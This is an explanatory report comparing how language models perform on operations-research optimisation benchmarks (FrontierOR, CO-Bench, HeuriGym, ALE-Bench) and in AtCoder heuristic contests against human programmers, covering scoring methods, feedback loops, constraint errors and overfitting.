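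The program a model writes can translate the description into variables, constraints and an objective and pass them to an exact solver such as Gurobi, which does the search. The program can instead contain its own heuristic, for example one that builds routes customer by customer and then swaps customers between vans. Translation mainly tests whether the model interprets the rules correctly, while a heuristic also tests whether the model can design a good search method.

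Translating a problem description into a solver program still leaves room for algorithm design. One bin-packing instance in *FrontierOR* has a reference solution of 53 bins, which Gurobi took 162 seconds to find. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program with a variable for each combination of item type and bin, which reached 53 bins in 306 seconds. Swapping the contents of two bins gives an equivalent solution that the solver treats as different, so this formulation contains a huge number of duplicates. GPT-5.6-Sol instead used packing patterns, which are sets of items that fit into one bin, and had the solver choose how many times to use each one. Its program started with a few patterns and repeatedly added ones that could improve the solution, a textbook technique called column generation. It reached 53 bins in 6.6 seconds.

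### Ten seconds per instance

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collects 36 problems, mainly from OR-Library, a public archive of test instances that dates from 1990. They include packing, cutting, scheduling, routing and facility location. The 6,482 test instances have up to 11,000 variables, and a program gets ten seconds on one processor to solve each one. Its score on an instance is the smaller of its solution's value and the best-known value, divided by the larger, so matching the best-known value scores 1. Infeasible solutions, crashes and timeouts score 0.

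The models came out in 2024 and early 2025. Some wrote a program in one attempt, a setting the benchmark labels "Direct Answer" although the model writes code. Others worked inside agent systems that could submit up to 64 versions for scoring on development instances. Sun and colleagues also wrote programs themselves, spending up to 30 minutes on each problem and using any tools they liked, including AI.

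| Method | Average score | Problems with no invalid test result | Test instances within 1% of the best-known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools | 0.30 | 8% | 19% |
| Gurobi | 0.32 | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 0.40 | 17% | 14% |
| o3-mini, one attempt | 0.57 | 36% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 0.65 | 36% | 22% |
| o3-mini, evolving programs (FunSearch) | 0.84 | 50% | 43% |
| o3-mini, repeatedly improving its best program | 0.84 | 56% | 45% |
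| Human experts, 30 minutes | 0.80 | 61% | 39% |

Feedback made more difference than the choice among the better models. It raised o3-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.84, while o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by 0.08 with a single attempt. The version that kept improving its best program beat the human experts on 25 of the 36 problems. But half an hour is very little time to design an algorithm, and the humans still produced valid solutions on more problems.

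The low scores of Gurobi and OR-Tools are weak evidence about exact solvers in general. The ten-second limit is too short for them to find the optimum on most of these instances, and a solver that has found no feasible solution by then scores 0. The scores also depend on the formulations, which o3-mini drafted and people corrected.

For example, one agent working on the travelling salesman problem first sped up its program with a data structure that finds nearby cities quickly. It then allowed more search steps and added random changes to escape tours that no small swap could shorten. Finally, it added simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a longer tour early in the search. All of these are textbook techniques, and Sun and colleagues note the lack of new algorithmic ideas.

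### Less familiar problems

A model that writes a good program for the travelling salesman problem may be reproducing one of the many on the web. *HeuriGym* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes that problem and satisfiability, and includes only problems whose most-cited paper had fewer than 1,000 citations. Its nine problems include airline crew pairing, pickup and delivery with time windows, protein design and several steps in chip design. For each problem, the model receives five small instances and its program's results on them, including any broken constraints, and can revise the program up to ten times. The final test uses larger instances.

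The benchmark combines two quantities, quality ($q$) and yield ($y$). Suppose a program runs on $m$ instances and finds feasible solutions for a subset $F$ of them. On instance $i$, its solution costs $a_i$ and the expert's costs $e_i$. Then

$$q = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{i \in F} \min\left(\frac{e_i}{a_i},\ 1\right), \qquad y = \frac{|F|}{m}, \qquad \text{QYI} = \frac{2qy}{q + y}.$$

The Quality-Yield Index (QYI) is the harmonic mean of quality and yield, which is closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary average is. A program with a quality of 0.9 and a yield of 0.5 scores 0.64 instead of 0.70. An expert program scores 1, and a program that beats the expert gets no extra credit.

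Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the nine models, at 0.62, followed by o4-mini at about 0.6. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored below 0.3. A program that comes within about 5 per cent of the expert on 46 per cent of the instances and fails on the rest also scores 0.62, so the index does not support Chen and colleagues' reading that the solutions are about 60 per cent as effective as the expert's. A firm could use such a program with its old method as a fallback, whereas a program that always works but produces solutions costing 60 per cent more than the expert's would be useless to it.

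Most failures were constraint violations. Within ten rounds, o4-mini's programs ran and produced output on every instance, but satisfied all the constraints on only 75 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs ran and produced output on 98 per cent of instances and satisfied all the constraints on 60 per cent. Other common errors were calls to nonexistent library functions, faulty logic in an otherwise reasonable method, and timeouts.

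Revision helped a lot here too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied the constraints on 9 per cent of instances at the first attempt and on 60 per cent within ten. Three systems that evolve a population of programs did worse than the plain loop, scoring about 0.45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro against 0.62 for the same model on its own. According to Chen and colleagues, these systems did not pass error messages and broken constraints back to the model, so they kept patching the same flawed program. In *CO-Bench*, where FunSearch did receive scores for each version, it was among the best methods. Feedback between attempts seems to matter more than whether the system evolves a population.

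### An hour per instance

Programs that do well on small instances can do worse on larger ones. FunSearch got the highest average score in *CO-Bench*, but it came last of three language-model systems on the hard instances of FrontierCO, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues described earlier. Largely the same group built both benchmarks. FrontierCO has only eight problems, all well studied, but its instances are larger and closer to practice, and programs have an hour for each instance.

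*FrontierOR* has 180 tasks, each with one tiny instance and five large ones. A typical large instance has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. The model writes a program, which may call Gurobi, from a description in ordinary prose without formulas. To save time, the benchmark runs the program on the large instances only if it comes within 10 per cent of the reference on the tiny one.

| Model | Programs that run | Feasible on large instances | Within 1% of Gurobi | Within 1% and no slower |
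|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 69% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 98% | 47% | 38% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93% | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 28% | 22% | 16% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 81% | 9% | 8% | 4% |

The largest drop is between the number of programs that run and the number that return feasible solutions. In one task, power stations must meet demand at the lowest cost, and a station that has just started up can produce only a limited amount. Qwen3.8-Max limited how much output could rise from one hour to the next but did not account for all stations starting switched off, so its plan had a station producing 167 units in the first hour, when the limit was 140. In another task, DeepSeek-R1 invented identification numbers for shipments that its plan had rejected, and the output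 failed the check.

Errors in the constraints and in the output format were the most common causes of failure across all models. For Claude Fable 5, coding errors were the largest category, at 32 per cent. Failures of heuristic search made up only a small share. That does not mean the models search well, because a program with the wrong constraints fails regardless of how well it searches.

Older and weaker models mostly handed the whole problem to the solver Gurobi, as LLaMA-4-Maverick did in 151 of its 152 classified programs. Stronger models more often used local search or combined a heuristic with a solver. In one task, the orienteering problem, the goal is to find a trip through some of 500 places that collects as many prizes as possible within a distance limit. Claude Opus 4.6 used only heuristics on the large instances, and its trips collected 7 to 20 per cent less than the reference.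 Claude Fable 5 built a trip with a heuristic and gave it to Gurobi as a starting point, and its results were within 0.01 per cent of the reference on all five instances. Both programs took about an hour.

A second experiment gave the model richer feedback on the 50 hardest tasks. Three systems started from the best one-shot model's programs and used GPT-5.6-Sol to revise them up to 20 times, based on results from one of five large instances. The other four stayed hidden. The best system, CORAL, in which several agents share notes, raised feasibility on the hidden instances from 65 to 96 per cent. The share that came within 1 per cent of Gurobi's solution quality and ran no slower rose from 51 to 78 per cent. Some of CORAL's developers also worked on *FrontierOR*, but the other two systems did nearly as well, reaching 76 per cent.

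CORAL's share was 98 per cent on the single development instance, about 20 points higher than on the hidden instances. In one task, a program revised by another system passed the development instance but exceeded the one-hour limit on all four hidden ones. This overfitting, described earlier, is unsurprising when a single instance guides 20 revisions. More development instances would probably reduce it but would take more computing.

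### The heuristic trap

If errors in constraints are the main problem, asking a model to write a clever search may only add more places to go wrong. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested this with 100 problems, of which 58 ask for any feasible solution and 42 for the best one. Three models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote each solver in three ways:

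- plain Python, with no solver, so that the model had to design the search;
- Python that states the constraints to CP-SAT, the exact solver in Google's OR-Tools;
- MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints, again with CP-SAT doing the search.

Each model got two versions of the prompt. One asked only for a correct solver, and the other also asked for speed and suggested heuristics, tighter bounds, extra constraints and rules for the order of the search. The models could revise a program up to four times if it crashed, returned output in the wrong format or took too long on a mid-sized instance, but they were not told whether its answers were right. The finished programs ran for up to 256 seconds per instance, and a separate checker tested every answer. For optimisation problems, only an optimal solution counted as correct.

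| Model | Solver | Correct, plain prompt | Correct, speed prompt | Share of returned answers correct, plain prompt | Same, speed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python | 63.4% | 63.0% | 81.2% | 80.7% |
| | Python with CP-SAT | 70.2% | 71.1% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| | MiniZinc with CP-SAT | 52.2% | 54.1% | 92.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python | 60.6% | 64.0% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| | Python with CP-SAT | 71.6% | 72.2% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
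| | MiniZinc with CP-SAT | 54.4% | 50.8% | 92.5% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python | 29.1% | 29.5% | 60.9% | 51.9% |
| | Python with CP-SAT | 43.9% | 36.5% | 83.9% | 67.8% |
| | MiniZinc with CP-SAT | 30.0% | 26.9% | 88.8% | 83.3% |

Every model produced the most correct answers when it stated the constraints in Python and left the search to CP-SAT. The models did much worse with MiniZinc, which used the same solver, so the difference must come from how well they write MiniZinc. When a MiniZinc program returned an answer, it was more likely to be right, because the language checks the model's statements before the search begins. In plain Python, nothing stops a program from returning a wrong answer in the right format. For a planner who has no checker, the right-hand columns of the table matter more than the left.

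Wang and colleagues use the term "heuristic trap" for cases where a request for speed leads the model to write code that compromises correctness. In plain Python, the model may replace a complete search with an approximate one. With CP-SAT, it may add a bound that it has not proved. For example, if the model limits a schedule to 40 hours when the shortest possible one takes 42, the solver will correctly report that no schedule meets the constraints, even though valid schedules exist for the original problem. In MiniZinc, the model may add so many constraints meant to help the solver that they slow it down or exclude valid solutions.

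On instances that both the speed-prompt and plain-prompt programs solved, the median speed gain was only between 3 and 12 per cent, and many instances took longer to solve with the speed prompt. Wang and colleagues then searched the programs for six risky patterns, such as unproved bounds and hand-made starting solutions, and compared each program with its plain-prompt counterpart.

By their own figures, the trap is milder than its name suggests. Of the 16 combinations of pattern and model that occurred, 12 had a slightly higher average share of correct answers with the speed prompt than without it. Unproved bounds raised GPT-5.3-Codex's share by 2.8 points on the problems concerned and lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's by 6.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the bounds, since GPT-5.3-Codex's were usually true. The speed prompt therefore mainly harmed the weakest model,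 while the two stronger models' gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The losses still matter to a firm, because nobody knows beforehand which problem will be affected.

The choice of instances also favours exact solvers. Wang and colleagues collected 4,577 instances but scored only the 2,565 that their own reference solver finished within 256 seconds. On these, stating the problem correctly is nearly enough. A planner would want a heuristic for the other 2,012, but the scoring would have counted even a solution within half a per cent of the optimum as wrong. The advice to formalise rather than optimise is well supported for problems that a solver can finish. For larger ones, the orienteering example suggests using a heuristic to give the solver a good starting point, which does not require the solver to rely on an unproved claim.

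### Errors in turning words into constraints

Even with the plain prompt, 11 to 16 per cent of the answers from the CP-SAT programs in Python were wrong. CP-SAT had satisfied the constraints it received, so these errors must have arisen when the models translated the problem descriptions into code. Wang and colleagues examined the twelve problems that accounted for most of the errors, 750 instances in all, and found four causes.

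In 38 per cent of these instances, the model had left out one or two constraints from a long description. In another 36 per cent, the model and the checker used different interpretations of the output format, which may be as much the fault of the description as of the model. In 16 per cent, the model had confused the problem with a more famous one. In the travelling purchaser problem, for example, the purchaser has to buy a list of goods as cheaply as possible and can skip markets, but one model required a visit to every market, as in the travelling salesman problem. Special values in the data, such as a zero that means something other than "no connection", caused the remaining 10 per cent.

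Kostis Michailidis, Dimos Tsouros and Tias Guns compared three modelling systems on DCP-Bench-Open, their collection of constraint problems that tests only the translation step. The models again did best with Python, in this case a high-level library. A firm could write its own checker and a few small instances with known answers to catch translation errors, such as an omitted rule, before the program plans real deliveries.

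### A study in which the model matched the specialists

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) reports much better results on three kinds of planning problem. In inventory control, a shop decides how much to order when deliveries take time and it does not know demand in advance. In queueing control, servers decide which of several queues to work on. In assortment optimisation, a shop chooses which products to offer, given that customers switch to another product when their favourite is missing.

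Baek tested four models in two ways. In the easier test, the model received a single instance with all its numbers and returned a solution. In the harder one, it saw only a mathematical description of the problem and the ranges of the parameters, and had to write one algorithm. Baek ran that algorithm unchanged on every instance, with a limit of about 30 seconds of computation for each. Each model got a single prompt without hints and a sandbox for running Python. Baek compared the results with the best result for each instance among the methods in the papers that introduced the instances.

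The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's results on the harder test. A positive figure means lower cost or higher revenue than the best existing method.

| Problem | Instances | Best existing methods | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, unmet demand lost, fixed delivery time | 19 | Exact solution for the six easiest, tuned ordering rules for the rest | +1.27% |
| Inventory, unmet demand lost, random delivery time | 7 | Tuned ordering rule | +0.60% |
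| Inventory with two suppliers | 6 | Exact solution | −0.03% |
| Warehouse supplying ten shops | 2 | Tuned ordering rule | +11.21% |
| Small queueing networks | 7 | Exact solution | 0.00% |
| Lines of 2 to 7 servers with 6 to 21 queues | 6 | Neural network trained separately for each instance | +5.00% |
| Assortments, three models of customer choice | 3,393 | Local search, linear programming, exact solver | 0.00% |

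Earlier models were much weaker at this. On the six easiest inventory instances, the solutions from GPT-5.1's algorithm cost 30 to 79 per cent more than the optimum, those from GPT-5.4's cost 2 to 3 per cent more, and those from GPT-5.6-Sol's cost at most 0.14 per cent more. The three models came out between November 2025 and July 2026.

Only some of these problems are NP-hard in the usual sense. Paat Rusmevichientong and colleagues proved in 2014 that choosing an assortment is NP-hard when customers fall into groups with different tastes, even with just two groups. In the nested model, where customers first choose a category and then a product, James Davis, Guillermo Gallego and Huseyin Topaloglu showed that the problem becomes NP-hard once customers can leave a category without buying, which Baek's version allows. Controlling general queueing networks is even harder, since Christos Papadimitriou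 and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that some versions need exponential time whether or not P equals NP.

The usual obstacle to solving the inventory problems exactly is the number of situations to consider. With a typical demand of five units, Baek's shop can order 0 to 15 units each time. If deliveries take four periods, three orders are outstanding, with $16^3 = 4{,}096$ possible combinations. If they take ten periods, nine orders are outstanding, with about 69 billion combinations.

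The general problem is NP-hard, but the test instances were not hard. All 628 instances with customer groups and a limit on the number of products contained only two kinds of product, and products of the same kind differed only in price. For any number of products of one kind, the best choice is the most expensive ones. A program can therefore try every pair of numbers, one for each kind, which is at most about 10,000 combinations for 200 products. Baek points this out and also tested new instances without the pattern. GPT-5.6-Sol's algorithm matched the comparison method on all of them, but so did the weaker models' algorithms, because a simple greedy search with local improvements solves these instances.

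The inventory and queueing results are more impressive, but the algorithms are close to known ones. GPT-5.6-Sol's ordering rule estimates how much stock will be left when a new order arrives and orders up to a target, with an extra buffer when that estimate is uncertain. Without the buffer, the rule already existed, but the original comparison did not include it. When both versions were tuned the same way, the buffer lowered costs by 0.45 per cent on average. For the lines of servers, the model wrote a variant of a rule that Jim Dai and Wuqin Lin published in 2005. Once Baek tuned the published family of rules, the variants differed by at most 0.25 per cent. Much of the apparent advantage thus comes from choosing a good known method and tuning it well, which is valuable to a firm without a specialist but is weaker evidence of invention.

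### Why GPT-5.6-Sol did well in one test and badly in another

GPT-5.6-Sol matched specialists in Baek's study but met the main criterion of *FrontierOR* on only 22 per cent of instances. Both results come from the same model, so a newer model cannot explain this difference, although it can explain why Baek's results are better than those of *CO-Bench* and *HeuriGym*, which used models from 2025 or earlier.

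The most likely explanation is that feasible solutions are easy to find in Baek's problems. Any order from 0 to 15 units and any assortment up to the permitted size are allowed, and only one of the ten problem classes has several numerical constraints at once. In *FrontierOR*, GPT-5.6-Sol returned a feasible solution for 305 of 900 large instances, but 265 of those solutions were within 1 per cent of Gurobi's or better.

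Baek also gave the models the exact mathematics, which the descriptions in *FrontierOR* avoid. This difference probably matters less than it seems. When *FrontierOR* added the mathematical formulation for 50 tasks, the average full-success rate across five models fell from 28.6 to 27.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5 gained 9 percentage points and three models did worse. GPT-5.6-Sol was not among the five.

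Feedback is a stronger candidate explanation. Baek's models could run and test their programs before submitting them, but models in the basic *FrontierOR* test could not. Removing the sandbox hardly changed Baek's results for inventory and assortment, but it did more harm in queueing, where the algorithm for the lines of servers went from 5 per cent better than the trained neural networks to 2.4 per cent worse. In *FrontierOR*, GPT-5.6-Sol revised other programs to 96 per cent feasibility once it could see which constraints they broke. Its low score therefore largely reflects what a model can do without seeing its mistakes, whereas a firm can show a model its mistakes.

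The scope of the request also affects the quality of the algorithm. When Baek asked for one algorithm to control any queueing network instead of one algorithm per type, GPT-5.6-Sol returned a reasonable general rule. On one small network, that rule's cost was 98 per cent above the optimum, while the more narrowly specified algorithm had almost matched the optimum. A haulage firm that describes its own rounds precisely is likely to get a better program than one that asks for a general routing solver.

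Memory could have helped the models in both studies, since the problems come from published papers. *FrontierOR* tested for this by giving each model the titles of the source papers and asking what methods they contained. Claude Fable 5 knew specific details of 103 of the 180. Its main score rose from 39 to 42 per cent when those tasks were left out, so recognising a paper gave it no visible advantage. Baek ran the finished inventory algorithms on new demand levels, penalties and delivery times, and GPT-5.6-Sol's algorithms beat the tuned rules on every instance. These were still instances of the same problem, however, and Baek leaves open how the models would do where no literature exists.

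*The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition that comes closer to answering that question. In January 2027, teams will build agents that write programs for 60 of the *FrontierOR* tasks, and in February the finalists will get problems from outside the benchmark. In the main track, the programs can use only open-source software and have between ten seconds and five minutes per instance, so a good result could not come from running Gurobi for an hour.

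## Contests in which the best possible score is unknown

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, has set new optimisation problems for human programmers in its Heuristic Contests since March 2021. It describes the goal as creating a better solution where the optimal one is difficult to find. Nobody has a reference solution, so AtCoder ranks the contestants' programs against one another. In May 2025 an AI agent came 21st in one of these contests, and in July 2026 an OpenAI system won the annual final against twelve of the strongest human contestants.

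### How a contest works

Each contest has one problem. Contestants receive a description, a program that generates random instances, and a simulator that draws a solution and computes its score. They submit a program, which AtCoder runs on 50 to 300 hidden instances, usually with a limit of 2 to 10 seconds per instance. Some contests last about four hours and others one or two weeks, according to *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from past contests. Around 1,000 people typically take part.

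In a 2021 AtCoder contest about food delivery, the program received 1,000 orders, chose 50 of them and planned a route that began and ended at the office and visited each order's restaurant before its customer. A route of length $T$ scored $10^8/(1000+T)$ points, so shortening a route from 5,000 to 4,900 raised its score from 16,667 to 16,949. AtCoder added up the scores over 100 instances, and a submission that returned an invalid route for any of them scored zero overall.

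In a long contest, AtCoder decides the final ranking on a new and larger set of instances. In a short one, it uses the same instances as the live leaderboard, so contestants can tune their programs to them. They have little to gain from this, because they can submit only once every five minutes, or about 48 times in four hours, and can use the generator to make as many similar instances as they want.

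### From task to score: the fishing net

AHC039, a four-hour contest on 10 November 2024, asked contestants to write a program that draws a fishing net on a map. Each instance is a square map, 100,000 units wide, with 5,000 mackerels and 5,000 sardines in clusters. The net is a polygon with horizontal and vertical edges. Its score is the number of mackerels inside minus the number of sardines inside, plus one, with a minimum of zero. *EvoDuet* (2026), which uses the problem as a test, gives the limits as 1,000 corners and a perimeter of 400,000, equal to the perimeter of the map. A program has two seconds for each of the 150 instances.

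Suppose a rectangular net holds 3,900 mackerels and 800 sardines, for a score of 3,101. Cutting a notch into the middle of one side to exclude 60 sardines and 15 mackerels gains 45 points, but it also adds four corners and lengthens the perimeter by twice the notch's depth. Once the net reaches the limit on corners or perimeter, the program can add a new notch only by removing a less valuable one. Good programs use simulated annealing to try a huge number of such changes in two seconds.

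In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried a different method on a variant of this contest. They wrote a program that divides the map into square cells and builds the net by adding one cell at a time. A language model, working inside FunSearch, rewrote only the function that rates the cells. The original function subtracted the number of sardines in a cell from the number of mackerels. The evolved one subtracts 1.3 for each sardine, takes into account cells up to 15 away in every direction, and gives higher scores to cells that touch several cells already in the net, which keeps the perimeter short.

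The evolved function scored 541,173 on the 150 instances that guided its evolution. On 1,500 new instances it averaged 3,521.9 per instance, or 528,285 for 150 instances, so part of the earlier score was probably due to overfitting. Veličković and colleagues estimate that it would have finished between 9th and 17th, a range that allows for luck in drawing the 150 instances. In a real contest everyone gets the same instances, so this luck affects ranks less than it affects scores.

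The same team had more success with Hash Code, a former Google contest in which teams saw the instances and submitted solutions instead of programs. Their evolved functions would have beaten the best human team in five of the eight qualifying rounds. But the team evolved a separate function for each instance, and the functions are fitted to those instances. One, for scheduling self-driving cars, can give a ride 20,000 bonus points if the car becomes free before time 3,600 or after time 20,900, and these constants would probably be useless for another city.

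Other groups have since worked on AHC039. The table gives scores up to 21 April 2026, mostly from Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, which collects published results.

| Entrant | Score | Average per instance |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleTES (AI) | 567,503 | 3,783.4 |
| TTT-Discover (AI) | 567,062 | 3,780.4 |
| Best human in the contest | 566,997 | 3,780.0 |
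| ShinkaEvolve (AI) | 558,026 | 3,720.2 |
| Second human | 557,212 | 3,714.7 |
| Third human | 554,334 | 3,695.6 |
| Fourth human | 552,933 | 3,686.2 |
| ALE-Agent (AI) | 550,647 | 3,671.0 |
| Fifth human | 549,746 | 3,665.0 |

On AHC039, TTT-Discover beat the best human by less than half a fish per instance. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) describes the method, in which an open model keeps training on the one problem it is trying to solve, over 50 rounds of 512 attempts each, at a cost of about $500. TTT-Discover started from ALE-Agent's program, which was already good enough for fifth place, while the human winner started from nothing and had four hours.

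The best contest score also understates what people can achieve. Imajuku and colleagues note that contestants often surpass it when they keep working afterwards. The score of 566,997 is therefore the best result of one afternoon, whereas the best-known solutions in a routing library may reflect years of work.

### From a rank to a rating

ALE-Bench contains 40 of the 49 rated contests held up to May 2025, and a smaller version has ten of them. A model reads the problem, tests programs on 50 public instances and any others it generates, and revises its program based on the scores. It then submits one program, once, to be scored on the hidden instances of the original contest. The benchmark ranks that score among those of the human contestants and converts the rank into a number called performance, on a scale from 0 to about 3,500.

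The conversion resembles the Elo ratings of chess. Under AtCoder's rules, the performance $X$ of someone who finishes at rank $r$ among $n$ rivals is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 6^{(X - a_i)/400}} = r - \frac{1}{2},$$

where $a_i$ summarises rival $i$'s past performances. Each term is the estimated probability that this rival beats a contestant of strength $X$, so the sum is the number of rivals one would expect to finish ahead. Suppose there are 1,000 rivals, all with a past performance of 1,500. Finishing 21st is then worth about 2,360 and finishing first about 3,200. If the rivals were all at 1,300, each figure would be 200 points lower, although the contestant's program might be exactly the same.

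As a shortcut, Imajuku and colleagues assign the model the performance of the human who finished at the same rank, interpolating where humans tied.

Performances over many contests can be combined as a plain average or as AtCoder's rating. The rating rewards high results and barely penalises low ones, because AtCoder wants people to enter contests they might do badly in, so it overstates the ability of a model that enters every contest. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rating of 2,104, in the top 12 per cent of human contestants, but its average performance of 1,520 was only in the top 22 per cent. It reached a performance of 1,600 on a third of the problems, while people with similar ratings do so on more than half. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend the average, which Epoch AI also shows by default on its copy of the benchmark's leaderboard.

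### The results of 2025

The table gives average performances from 2025. In the one-attempt setting, the model could revise its program only if the program failed to run properly. The other entrants had four hours and saw their scores.

| Entrant | Problems | Short contests | Long contests | All | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one attempt | 40 | 1,116 | 946 | 1,044 | $0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, four hours | 40 | 1,293 | 1,114 | 1,217 | $2.14 |
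| Gemini 2.5 Pro, four hours | 40 | 1,389 | 1,301 | 1,352 | $11.13 |
| o4-mini, four hours | 40 | 1,677 | 1,307 | 1,520 | $7.17 |
| Average human | 40 | 1,252 | 1,257 | 1,260 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, four hours | 10 | 1,160 | 1,237 | 1,198 | $11.10 |
| ALE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100.33 |

o3 had the highest average of the 22 models with one attempt, and it was still below the average human. Feedback made a large difference here, as it did in the benchmarks of the previous section. The four-hour runs raised the averages by more than 400 points.

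ALE-Agent is a coding agent that the company Sakana AI built for these contests. It keeps a tree of programs, picks the most promising one, and has the model write 30 revised versions at once. Its prompts include specific suggestions, such as a faster data structure or a better set of moves for simulated annealing. It produced roughly 1,000 programs per problem, compared with more than 100 for o4-mini. With the suggestions alone, the agent averaged 1,264 on the ten problems. Adding the wide search raised this to 1,879, so most of the gain came from trying many more programs.

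ALE-Agent did much better in short contests than in long ones, partly because it had four hours for each problem, while the original long contests lasted between 199 and 343 hours. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* also reports that the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, misjudged how long its programs would run, and kept refining parts that hardly affected the score.

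### Live contests and the finals of 2025 and 2026

With AtCoder's permission, ALE-Agent also entered live contests, so no model could have seen the problems or their solutions beforehand. It came 154th in AHC046. On 18 May 2025 it came 21st among more than 1,000 people in AHC047, having climbed from 82nd place by giving its simulated annealing a richer set of moves.

Its first win came on 14 December 2025 in AHC058, a four-hour contest with 804 participants. The task was to choose which machines to upgrade over 500 turns, where some machines make apples and others make machines. The score depended on the logarithm of the final number of apples, so each doubling added the same amount. Sakana AI puts the cost at about $1,300 for 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 calls to Gemini 3 Pro, which is about 20 calls a minute in total.

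Sakana AI describes the winning program as a novel algorithm that beat the intended solution. The experts whose comments it collected were more measured. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models and was stunned by the result, but thought people had still done better at the greedy part, which builds the initial plan. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, was impressed by how the agent rebuilt large parts of a plan at once. He also pointed out that the human runner-up, yosupo, had used the same kind of large moves, so the idea was within reach of a strong contestant even though it was new to the problem's author. After the win, the agent's rating would have put it 66th among active users.

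The annual final is a stronger test, because only top contestants qualify. The 2025 final in July had one problem and lasted ten hours, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, which also names OpenAI as the sponsor. OpenAI entered a model that worked without human help throughout. It led for most of the day, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) notes that he is a former OpenAI employee. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5 per cent. That percentage depends on how the problem awards points, and it does not measure how far either program was from the best possible result.

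The 2026 final in July lasted two days. The organisers offered 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize of a million, to a human who beat the AI, and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that they chose a problem designed to help people. OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho guessed that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this is hard to predict. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* describes rules that barred submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 8:00 on the second, and based the final ranking on inputs not used for the provisional one. The break applied to submissions, so an AI system, which needs no sleep, could in principle have worked through it.

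The next day OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where each problem has a correct answer. The scores of 8,300 for OpenAI and 4,300 for the best human in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) are from that division, not the heuristic one. In the same article, Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it for using more computing power, and that it had no internet access. Without a figure for the computing power, it is hard to judge how much of the victory came from a better model and how much from running it more.

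### The AI track of SAT Competition 2026

The 2026 SAT Competition, a contest for satisfiability solvers, offered prizes in its AI track only to AI-tuned solvers that beat the best solver made without AI, so coming first in a weak field was not enough.

The task is also closer to improving an existing solver than to writing one from a description, since the source code of leading solvers is public and an entrant can start from it. The time limits are far longer than AtCoder's. In recent years the competition's main track has given each solver up to 5,000 seconds for each of about 400 formulas. It ranks solvers by average running time, counting each unsolved formula as 10,000 seconds. Solving one more formula in 1,000 seconds therefore lowers the average by 22.5 seconds. Two good solvers can be that close, so a narrow win over the best human-made solver could depend on which formulas the organisers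 picked.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

Imajuku and colleagues argue that a contest without a known optimum stays useful after AI systems overtake the best humans, because scores can keep rising. Ranks, however, cannot rise past first place. TTT-Discover and SimpleTES would both have come first in AHC039, so they would have the same performance there, even though SimpleTES scored 441 points more. A system that won all 40 contests would be at the top of the scale. The benchmark's designers anticipate this and suggest ranking AI systems against each other on raw scores. That works on a single problem, but the raw scores of different problems have no common unit, so someone would have to choose how to combine them.

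Ranks also depend on who competes. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* lists the twelve people in the 2026 final, with ratings from 2,904 to 3,332. They held places 2 to 13 in the season's qualifying ranking, and Psyho, the only person who had beaten OpenAI's model a year earlier, was not among them. His absence probably didn't change the result, given the size of the AI's lead, but it would matter in a close contest.

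Human ranks in ordinary contests may become harder to interpret as contestants use AI. AtCoder has restricted some uses of generative AI since June 2025, and it surveyed contestants about the rules when they registered for AtCoder Heuristic Contest 059. The 40 contests in ALE-Bench ended before those rules took effect, when AI help was less useful.

The comparison between people and AI systems is least equal in computing power. AtCoder runs every program on the same kind of machine, and ALE-Bench copies that machine. *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025) also reports identical hardware for everyone in the 2025 final. But that can only apply to the computers that run the programs, because a large language model needs a data centre to write them. ALE-Bench's rules allow unlimited computing power during development. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program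 at most a dozen times in four hours, while an AI system manages about 100 revisions and ALE-Agent generates hundreds or thousands of candidates.

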